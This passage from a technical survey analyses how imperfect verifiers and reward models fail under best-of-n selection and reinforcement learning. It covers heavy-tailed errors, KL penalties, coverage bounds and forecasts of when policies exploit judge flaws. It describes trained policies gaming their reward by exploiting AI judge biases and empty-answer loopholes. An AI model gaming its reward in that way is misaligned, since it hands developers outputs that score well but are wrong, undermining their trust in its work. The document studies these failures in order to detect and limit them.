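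Differences in the kind of error explain some apparent contradictions between studies. Plesner and colleagues found that an imperfect verifier was good enough when its verdicts were reversed at random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found no safe level of noise when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own common mistakes, which rewards the policy for becoming more confident in those mistakes.

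The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results rest on one random seed or one pairing of policy and judge. Some Qwen models had probably already seen popular mathematics benchmarks, which can make even a useless reward look effective. Gupta and Joshi therefore compare the direction of effects across studies rather than their size. They found no training studies on verifiers for long tasks performed by AI agents.

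This view can also be circular. If researchers call an error exploitable only after a policy has exploited it, the claim that exploitable errors do the most harm is true almost by definition. The claim is useful to a developer only if some measurement can identify such errors in advance.

### Whether exploitability can be known before training

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for an error to spread. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct output and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Let H stand for the accepted errors, G for the correct outputs and N for the rejected ones, and let s be the direction in which the policy's parameters must change to make a group more likely. Then q grows if

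(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term is positive if changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct outputs. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q. While accepted errors are rare, q is close to zero, so the first term, which depends on the kind of error, usually determines whether they start to spread. Their rate matters more once they have spread.

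Evaluating either term requires knowing which accepted outputs are wrong, and Moya and colleagues prove that this cannot be determined from the training record. Suppose two cases have the same policy and verifier, but every accepted output is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same outputs and updates with the same probabilities. Any alarm based only on this record is therefore equally likely to go off in either case. Telling the cases apart requires outside knowledge of correctness, though sometimes a glance at the outputs is enough.

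A short trial run with such checks may still end too early. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi gave AI judges biases, such as a preference for certain words or for self-praise. They report that policies never exploited two of the eight biases and exploited the other six only after 68 to 478 steps, so a 60-step trial would have missed all six.

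Checks before training can locate errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran stricter tests on them. The tasks with the most false positives in this check were largely the ones where training later rewarded wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). But the check did not predict how much harm would follow. There was hardly any in this case, although the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs.

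Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, come closest to a forecast. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer that AI judges sometimes accept, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each one they measured how often the policy produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it. With 256 outputs per training step,

exposure = 256 × share of outputs with the pattern × share of these that the judge accepts

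Exposure is the expected number of rewarded outputs per step that contain the pattern. A pattern that appears in 4% of outputs and that the judge accepts 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that appears in 1% of outputs and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is much better at rejecting it.

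The policy exploited some pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of these runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often in only two. Lyu and colleagues then recorded a prediction of the pattern before each of ten further runs, and nine predictions were correct. All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. Correct answers are rare there, so an accepted empty answer stands out more from its group and gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy problems.

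These forecasts cover only flaws that someone has already listed. A bug search like the one in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* can add to the list, but it does not show how often a policy would trigger each flaw. Lyu and colleagues also used a single small policy, and only 19 of its 174,760 ordinary outputs matched any of the 14 patterns. They had to fine-tune it to produce matching answers, and without that step it exploited nothing in 300 training steps.

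Initial exposure also does not predict what happens after the first exploit. In some runs, a pattern with lower initial exposure later replaced the first one. Once most outputs in a group contain the first pattern, the average reward is high, so only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can earn an above-average reward.

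## How much is lost by selecting the highest score

The three views differ first on the size of a verifier's largest errors. The loss of quality from selecting the highest score depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

### Normally distributed errors

The mildest case is regressional Goodhart with normally distributed errors. Each output's score is its true quality plus an independent error. Both have a mean of 0, and the variance is 1 for true quality and 0.25 for the error.

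Because 1 is four times 0.25, true quality behaves like the sum of four independent pieces, each with the same distribution as the error. The score is then the sum of five identical pieces. If all we know is that the score is s, each piece contributes s/5 on average, and four of the five belong to true quality:

expected true quality = s × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 × s

For other variances, the factor is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of the two variances.

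The scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.12, and the highest of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning output in best-of-1,000 therefore has an average score of about 3.6 but an average true quality of about 2.9. Its score is too high by about 0.7 on average, even though the average error on ordinary outputs is zero.

The developer loses less than this shortfall suggests. A perfect verifier would have selected an output with a quality of 3.24, so the errors lower quality by about 0.34, and drawing about 4,000 samples instead of 1,000 would make up for it. Further selection always helps, because quality averages 80% of the score, however high the score is.

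In this case, ordinary accuracy, measured by the correlation between score and quality (here 0.89), determines the result for every n. But real verifiers can do worse than their correlation implies. Reddy and Karmakar measured a correlation of about 0.50 in one of their simulated tasks, but at n = 4,096 the verifier achieved only 0.32 of a perfect verifier's gain.

### Light and heavy tails

An output with a very high score could be a good output with a moderate error or an average output with a larger one. For a given score, each extra unit of true quality makes the error one unit smaller. Which kind of output is more likely therefore depends on how much more common the smaller error is. The table shows this for three error distributions: a normal distribution and a two-sided exponential distribution, both with a variance of 0.25, and a power law whose probability density falls with the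 fourth power of the error.

| Size of the error | Normal: an error one unit smaller is more common by a factor of | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 17 | 16 |
| 5 | 66 million | 17 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 17 | 1.5 |

With normal errors, the factor grows without limit, so higher scores are increasingly strong evidence of quality. With exponential errors, it stays at 17, and the expected quality of the highest-scoring outputs levels off (at 2.83 if true quality is normal with a variance of 1). With power-law errors, it falls towards 1. An error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so an extreme score is hardly any evidence of quality, and the selected outputs are on average no better than ordinary ones.

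*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when true quality has an upper limit, the outcome of best-of-n depends on how the verifier's errors are distributed. As n grows, the selected output's quality approaches the best possible if the errors are normal, reaches a plateau if they are exponential, and returns to average if they are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

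A heavy tail can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a second judge scores 999 outputs in 1,000 perfectly. On the remaining one it makes an upward error so large, and so variable in size, that whichever output has the largest of these errors wins regardless of its quality. The table compares the expected true quality of the outputs that the two judges select:

| Samples n | Normal errors | Rare, huge errors |
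|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

With up to 100 samples, the second judge is slightly better, and it would also do better on most accuracy tests. At 10,000 samples, the second judge's selections are no better than a random output. This example is the strongest mathematical support for the view that ordinary accuracy is weak evidence of how a judge performs under strong optimization, because it requires neither a clever policy nor a connection between errors and quality.

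El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify degrees of failure by the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring outputs. With normal errors, this correlation shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. With exponential errors, it reaches zero, so further selection is useless. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, which occurs with power-law errors and a true quality between 0 and 1, the correlation becomes negative, so further selection does harm.

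They also give a rule of thumb for the power-law case. If the correlation across all outputs is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits would rule out even best-of-10 for most verifiers. But they come from an approximation for very small errors, and the errors at a correlation of 0.9 are hardly that small. The limits also do not apply to normal errors. In the first example of this section, the correlation was 0.89 and quality kept rising.

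### When bad outputs have the larger errors

All these results assume that errors are independent of quality. If errors vary more for bad outputs than for good ones, selection can do harm even when the errors are normally distributed, as in Yudkowsky's example with ten actions.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a race between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

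n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Suppose correct answers score 2 on average and wrong ones 0, and the scores of correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is also 1, they never catch up. If it is 1.5, they catch up at about 3,000 samples, and if it is 2, at about seven. The judge's accuracy on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer falls much less dramatically across these three cases, from 92% to 87% to 81%. (The formula gives the order of magnitude and not the exact peak.)

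El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true quality, but have the longest tails for the worst outputs. As selection gets stronger, the expected quality of the selected output falls without limit. A test that measures only the mean and variance of the errors could not detect this risk. These examples most strongly support the view that the kind of error matters more than the rate, because the outcome depends on which outputs have the large errors.

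### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty fails to discourage outputs that the original model would almost never produce. The argument first appeared in a series of forum posts, including *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*.

Take a policy that behaves like the original model except that, in a small share α of cases, it produces outputs whose original probability was q. Its KL divergence is about

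KL = α × log(α / q)

The cost is proportional to how often the policy departs from the original model, but it grows only with the logarithm of how improbable the new outputs were. Suppose scores above t have an original probability of 1/t³. A policy can raise its average score by 10 in many ways:

- It can produce outputs that score about 1,000 in 1% of cases. Their original probability was one in a billion, so the divergence is 0.01 × log(10⁷), or 0.16 nats.
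- It can produce outputs that score about a million in one case in 100,000. Their original probability was 10⁻¹⁸, so the divergence is 0.00001 × log(10¹³), or 0.0003 nats.

As the verifier's errors become more extreme, the same gain in average score requires less KL divergence from the original model, and the divergence needed approaches zero. True quality barely changes, because nearly all the outputs are ones the original model would have written. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

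Kwa and Thomas call such an outcome catastrophic, meaning only that all the benefit of optimization is lost. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to raise both the score and the divergence, in which case quality may rise too. They expect more trouble when developers hold the divergence at a fixed value, since making rare errors more extreme is then an easy way to gain reward. The problem does not arise when the reward has an upper limit, as it does with a verifier that only accepts or rejects.

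Best-of-n cannot exploit a heavy tail so easily, because it makes no output more than n times as likely, while the second policy above makes some outputs 10¹³ times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for moderately heavy tails, the best-of-n score grows no faster than a power of log n. Even with this limit on the score, true quality can return to its starting level, as it did with the second judge.

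### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. One is based on Pythia and has 1.4 billion parameters, and the other, Starling, has 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 answers by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous.

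Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the experiment also used an algorithm that changes tokens step by step to raise the Starling score. It found nothing worth exploiting. The best sequence was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

This is only indirect evidence for graceful degradation, because Kwa and colleagues did not measure true quality. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. They also note that errors and quality are probably not independent in practice, and that some natural rewards, such as trading profits, have heavy tails.

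Gui and colleagues compared the share of correct answers among the top-scoring eighth with the share among all answers. They did this for 13 reward models on each of five benchmarks, using public data with 32 answers per question from each of four language models. The top eighth had a smaller share of correct answers in only six of the 65 combinations, all on a set of Python exercises.

Some of those six failures were serious. With a 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model, apparently the one that Kwa and colleagues had tested, choosing the best of 32 programs was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than choosing one at random. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 points at n = 32. A reward model whose scores look harmless overall can therefore rank the wrong programs highest. The spread of the highest scores was a poor guide to which combinations would benefit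 from a smaller n.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs, by contrast, was a good guide, nearly as good as checking the top-scoring answers. Both findings support the view that accuracy falls gradually and predictably, since mild selection usually improved the results and ordinary accuracy identified most of the exceptions. But the data stop at 32 samples, and an error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs would almost never appear in so few.

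### Resampling until something passes

With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, a developer can keep sampling until it accepts an output. The verifier's precision on the question is then a ceiling on accuracy, just as it is when best-of-n breaks ties at random. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a fixed number of samples. Let a be the probability that a single sample is both correct and accepted, and let s be the probability that it is accepted at all. If the developer submits a random accepted output, and counts it as a failure when there is none, then

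chance of success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The first factor is the precision, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample. For a model that is right 1% of the time and a verifier with error rates of 5%, a is 0.95% and s is 5.9%:

| Samples n | Perfect verifier | Verifier with 5% error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 16.1% |
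| 1,000 | 100.0% | 16.1% |

With few samples, the imperfect verifier looks almost as good as a perfect one, because the developer's main problem is finding any acceptable output. As the number of samples grows, they are more likely to include an acceptable output, and the verifier's false positives matter more.

Training can reach the same limit. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the reward is only accept or reject, the ideal policy under a KL penalty approaches the distribution from resampling as the penalty shrinks to zero. This is why the policy rewarded for "studies confirm" ended up 91% correct, which was the verifier's precision on the original outputs. Real training can end below this limit, as it did with the keyword "python".

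In *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how far repeated sampling can raise accuracy on code. They sampled programs from models of different strengths for two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger sets of tests to determine which programs were correct. Several weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited sampling, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

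A program with a hidden bug can also be worse than no program. When Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as +1 and a wrong one that passed as −4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. Models solve the easy problems in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. This effect was much weaker for some models than for others.

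Iyengar reanalysed the data and found what looks like the opposite pattern. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because Iyengar's figures are the share of wrong programs that pass, while the earlier result is the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model's share is lower because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though they are harder to catch, as Zhou and colleagues found with AI judges.

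Adding more judges does not always raise the ceiling. When Iyengar took majority votes of AI judges on MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, a proportionally larger increase. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting mostly confirmed those mistakes. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls raised precision on 86% of the questions.

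### Why small samples do not predict large ones

Many verifiers give a numerical score that a developer can turn into a verdict by choosing a threshold. Each threshold accepts a share T of the correct answers and a share F of the incorrect ones (the false positive rate). Plotting T against F for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Strict thresholds lie near the origin, where both rates are low.

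Dorner and colleagues show that this curve and the model's own accuracy, π, fully determine the accuracy of best-of-n on a question. For n = 2,

accuracy = π² + 2π(1 − π) × pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is how often the verifier scores a correct answer above a wrong one, and it equals the area under the whole curve. For very large n, only the slope of the curve at the origin matters. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, the accuracy approaches

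mπ / (mπ + 1 − π)

The slope is the rate at which the strictest thresholds accept correct answers divided by the rate at which they accept wrong ones. If a verifier's strictest threshold accepts some correct answers and no wrong ones, its accuracy approaches 100% instead of a lower limit.

Two imaginary judges show how far apart these quantities can be. The first gives its top score to half of the correct answers and the same lower score to everything else, for a pairwise accuracy of 75%. The second ranks answers perfectly except that 1% of wrong answers get the highest score of all, for a pairwise accuracy of 99%. If the model is right 30% of the time, best-of-n gives:

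| Samples n | Judge with 75% pairwise accuracy | Judge with 99% pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.5% | 50.6% |
| 10 | 83.8% | 90.7% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 0.1% |

Dorner and colleagues prove that for any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of samples already tested, other verifiers would have given almost exactly the same results so far but would end up at 0% or 100% accuracy. If higher scores always mean a higher chance of being correct, accuracy can't fall as the number of samples grows, but even then the early results can't be used to predict how far it will rise.

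Milder versions occur with real models. When Qwen3-1.7B answered a school mathematics question, several AI judges gave nearly identical results up to n = 3 and then diverged. Across the whole GSM8K benchmark, judges with 4 and 32 billion parameters were equally good for small n but not for larger n.

These results are consistent with the forecast by Gao and colleagues, which correctly extended a curve from n = 1,000 to 60,000. But they show that such a forecast relies on the curve keeping its shape, which results at smaller n can't guarantee. Supporters of graceful degradation therefore need evidence from large n that real verifiers follow regular curves.

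A developer who measures an accept-or-reject verifier's error rates directly can make forecasts without that assumption. Iyengar used 32 labeled samples per problem and the success formula to forecast results for up to 8,192 samples, with simulated verifiers on mathematics and programming problems. The average error was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for a power law extrapolated from the early results. With real tests as the verifier, the gap was smaller, with errors of 2.1 points for the formula and 2.8 for the power law. The power law was more accurate when the developer instead submitted the highest-scoring program, on software engineering tasks with up to 16 attempts. Its error was 1.6 points, compared with 3.3 for a version of the formula for that case.

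## What happens when outputs leave the range on which the judge was tested

The three views also differ on whether a high score still indicates a good output when the output is unlike any the judge has scored before. If the judge's errors are only noise, their distribution stays the same no matter how strong the optimization is. In extremal Goodhart, the errors grow as optimization moves the outputs away from those in the accuracy test.

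### A straight line through a curved relationship

Suppose that the true quality of an answer depends only on its length, L words:

true quality = L/100 − L²/100,000

Longer answers are better up to 500 words, where quality peaks at 2.5, and worse after that. A developer has expert ratings for answers of 100 words (0.9) and 300 words (2.1), and builds a judge by drawing a straight line through the two:

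proxy score = 0.3 + 0.006 × L

| Length (words) | True quality | Proxy score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| 300 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 3.3 | +0.8 |
| 800 | 1.6 | 5.1 | +3.5 |
| 1,200 | −2.4 | 7.5 | +9.9 |

The error is (L − 100)(L − 300)/100,000, where L is the answer's length in words. It is at most 0.1 in magnitude between 100 and 300 words, but far outside that range it grows roughly with the square of the length. The judge ranks every pair of answers in that range correctly, so its pairwise accuracy there is 100%, but it ranks every pair above 500 words in the wrong order.

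The amount of harm depends on the optimizer. Suppose the lengths of ordinary answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and best-of-n always returns the longest answer. At n = 1,000, that answer averages 362 words and has a quality of about 2.3, up from 1.6. Only one ordinary answer in a billion is longer than 500 words, so best-of-n is safe at any practical n. Reinforcement learning, however, can change how long the policy's answers are, and the proxy score rewards longer answers even past 500 words.

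Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of extremal Goodhart. In the first, the judge is too simple, like the straight line here. Better data from the tested range can help in principle, since a quadratic curve through exact ratings at 100, 200 and 300 words would match true quality at every length. But an error of just 0.05 in the rating at 200 words would shift the curve's prediction at 1,200 words by about 5. In the second version, the relationship itself changes outside the tested range. Their example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for, a fault that could not be detected from data collected in ordinary winds.

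### When possible outputs run out

A limit on which outputs are possible can also break the link between score and quality. Garrabrant illustrates this with two correlated normal variables restricted to the inside of a circle. For instance, if score and quality each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, removing every output for which score² + quality² is more than 16 excludes only about 0.3% of outputs and hardly changes the correlation.

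Outputs with a score of 2 then have an average quality of 1.60, and those with a score of 3 average 2.07. The average falls to 1.67 at a score of 3.5, and an output with the maximum score of 4 must have a quality of zero, because the circle allows no other value at that score. About one output in 2,000 scores above 3, and one in 200,000 above 3.5, so a test on a few thousand outputs would show a strong correlation and no sign of the decline.

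*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a training run in which answers hit a token limit. Qwen3-8B was trained on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words. The reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, more than would fit in the 256 tokens the model could write. Answers grew from an average of 136 tokens early in training to 250 in the second half. The model had to state its verdict on the last line, and the token limit increasingly cut that line off. The share of answers with a verdict fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

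Sahoo and Shenk could not rule out that the model had also learned to avoid giving a verdict. Their reward never measured correctness, so the run shows what a limit on outputs can do, but not how a judge that is highly accurate on ordinary outputs would fail.

### Telling this effect from noise

In the simple regressional model, average quality never falls as the score rises, so a falling curve must have another cause. The cause could still be heavy-tailed noise, which the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives as a reason not to optimize too hard.

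If the average quality of best-of-n outputs falls below that of randomly chosen outputs, the judge's errors must depend on the outputs in some way. If the errors were independent of quality, a better output would be at least as likely to win as a worse one, whatever the distribution of the errors, so best-of-n would do at least as well on average as picking at random.

Some real reward models fail this test. Huang and colleagues used OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, to choose among 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. OASST's choices were 5.6% less accurate than random answers from Phi-3-Mini. Three larger reward models improved accuracy by 4.1% to 13.1%. The drop in accuracy rules out independent noise in OASST but doesn't prove that unfamiliar answers caused it, since larger errors on familiar kinds of wrong answers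 could have the same effect.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested the role of unfamiliar answers more directly. They used the reward model OASST to select answers by Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They then trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for ordinary GSM8K answers. The network predicts poorly for answers unlike those, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is.

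Subtracting this measure from the score cut the decline from 7.7 points to 1.5 on GSM8K and from 15.6 to 7.5 on BigBench-Hard, so unfamiliar answers probably caused much of the decline. But choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked even better on BigBench-Hard, with 22.1% accuracy at n = 512. Familiar answers may just be correct more often, in which case subtracting the measure would help even if the reward model were no less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

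Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had already observed this rise and fall in 2021, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K. They trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier on 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems. When the verifier chose among new solutions, accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a longer search finds more solutions that fool the verifier.

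The training set had about 750,000 solutions, so a mistake that occurs in one solution in 1,000 on every problem would have appeared about 750 times. The mistakes that still fooled the verifier were probably much rarer, or specific to a few problems. Cobbe and colleagues got better results from a majority vote among the top-ranked solutions than from the single best one. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 when the verifier ranked 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 when it ranked 3,200. A vote helps if the solutions that fool the verifier reach different wrong answers.

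The questions can be unfamiliar too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models against rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, and tested them on questions from other datasets. True quality declined most on these unfamiliar questions. In the medical case, it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In the science case, true quality fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

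### A geometric account and a stopping rule

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied how often and why the true reward declines when a proxy for it is optimized. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal, and paired each true reward with a series of proxies that resembled it less and less. As they optimized the proxies harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments.

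One explanation represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a shape with flat faces, and each reward rises fastest in a particular direction. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, optimizing the proxy raises both at first. Eventually the point reaches a face of the shape and has to move along it, and the direction that still raises the proxy may then lower the true reward.

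For example, suppose two numbers, x and y, describe a policy. Neither can be negative, and 2x + y cannot exceed 14. The true reward is x + y and the proxy is x, which puts them at an angle of 45 degrees. Starting from x = 0 and y = 4, the policy goes through two stages:

1. It raises x to 5 without changing y. The proxy rises from 0 to 5 and the true reward from 4 to 9.
2. It has now reached the limit, so each further unit of x costs two units of y. At x = 7 and y = 0, the proxy is 7 and the true reward has fallen back to 7.

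Neither reward changes its formula along the way. The decline comes entirely from the limit, as in Garrabrant's circle.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop optimizing. The developer needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, and stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. In the example, θ is 45° and the steepest gain is 1, so the threshold is about 0.71. The proxy gains 1 per unit of distance in the first stage and 0.45 in the second, so the developer stops at the limit, where the true reward is 9.

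The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but the policies lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. They lost reward because the rule has to protect against the worst true reward within the angle. In the example, a true reward of x − y is also at 45 degrees to the proxy and would have risen from 1 to 7 in the second stage, but the rule gives up that gain.

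Choosing θ is the main difficulty. If the real angle is larger than the developer's bound, the guarantee no longer holds. The developer cannot get the bound from ordinary accuracy, because the angle gives situations that an untrained policy hardly ever reaches the same weight as any others. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with expert judgments of the true reward. They did not test the rule on language models, for which even the distance between two policies would take a lot of computation to measure in this way.

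### What coverage guarantees

Coverage is how well the tested outputs represent those that the optimizer will reach. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coefficient:

C = the average of π(y) / π₀(y) over outputs y drawn from π

The coverage measure C is the KL divergence without the logarithm, so outputs that have become far more likely affect it much more. It equals 1 if the policy has not changed, and higher values mean worse coverage. If a model is right 10% of the time and optimization removes all its wrong answers, every correct answer becomes ten times as likely and C is 10.

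Let ε again be the judge's root mean squared error on ordinary outputs. Then for any policy,

average size of the error on the new outputs ≤ ε × √C

This bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and holds for every kind of error. It grows with C in the same way that the possible loss from best-of-n grows with n.

The judge that scores answers by length has an ε of 0.083. The table shows what happens if training raises the average length and leaves the spread unchanged:

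| Average length (words) | C | Bound on the average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| 250 | 2.7 | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| 300 | 55 | 0.61 | +0.03 |
| 350 | 8,100 | 7.5 | +0.15 |
| 500 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 5 million | +0.83 |

The guarantee is useless by 350 words, although the judge is still fairly accurate at that length. The bound has to hold for the worst judge with the same ε, and most judges are better than that. But Huang and colleagues prove that no method of choosing outputs can have a much stronger guarantee based on ε and C alone. For any method and any C of at least 16 that the model allows, some combination of judge and true quality makes the method fall short of a policy with coverage C by at least a quarter of ε√C. A stronger guarantee requires knowing something about the kind of errors the judge makes.

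Best-of-n does not always achieve the best possible guarantee, because it needs a large n when coverage is poor, and a larger n makes it more likely to select an answer the judge overrates. Even with the best choice of n, the upper bound on its loss shrinks only in proportion to ε to the power 2/3, where ε is the judge's error. Cutting the judge's error to one-eighth therefore cuts the bound to a quarter, while the best possible method would cut it to an eighth. This disadvantage disappears when answers are either right or wrong and the aim is to produce only correct ones, because the ideal policy then raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor.

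### When staying close protects, and what it costs

Since the guarantee weakens as C grows, Huang and colleagues propose a method that keeps C small. It multiplies each output's probability by an amount proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and drops outputs below the threshold. With scores from 0 to 1 and a penalty strength of 0.05, no output becomes more than about 20 times as likely. A KL penalty of the same strength allows a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, so rare outputs that the judge overrates can become far more likely.

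With the weak OASST reward model on GSM8K, this method was 0.9% more accurate than random choice, while best-of-8,192 was 5.6% less accurate. With the strongest reward model, it improved accuracy by 12.4% and best-of-n improved it by 13.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Caution therefore helped when the judge was poor, with little loss of accuracy when it was good. However, these figures use the penalty strength that worked best, which a developer without the correct answers would have to guess.

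For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, calculate exactly what a limit on C costs. If a share s of ordinary outputs is correct, the highest accuracy that a perfect verifier can reach is

s + √(s × (1 − s) × (C − 1)), up to a maximum of 100%

With an imperfect verifier, their method keeps some rejected outputs so as not to exceed the limit. For a model that is right 10% of the time and a verifier with error rates of 5%, the formulas give:

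| Limit on C | Perfect verifier | Verifier with 5% error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 70% | 57% |
| 10 or more | 100% | 68% |

The verifier's errors do more harm as the limit loosens, but accuracy never falls. It levels off at 68%, the verifier's precision, which is the usual ceiling for resampling. Tightening the limit therefore gives no protection in this case and only lowers accuracy. Best-of-n also has to stop early under a tight limit. Even with a perfect verifier, it can draw at most four samples when the limit is 2 and eleven when it is 5. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore recommend their method for tight limits and best-of-n for loose ones. Experiments with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models matched their formulas.

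Keeping optimized outputs close to the original distribution helps when the judge's worst errors are on outputs that were rare before optimization, but not when those errors were already common. Yu and colleagues consider limits on the whole distribution too conservative, because they discourage all unfamiliar outputs equally, including better ones. Their own penalty applies to individual answers, but it also lowers the score of a good answer that the small network marks as unfamiliar.

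In the example with answer lengths, a limit of 10 nats of KL divergence would let training raise the average length from 200 words to 424. Quality at 424 words is about 2.4, close to the peak of 2.5, while training without a limit could reach 1,200 words and a quality of −2.4. But if the straight line were right and quality kept rising with length, the same limit would hold quality to 2.8, when 1,200 words would give 7.5. Between 100 and 300 words, where the developer has ratings, true quality in these two cases never differs by more than 0.1.

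## Whether trained models aim for the judge's errors

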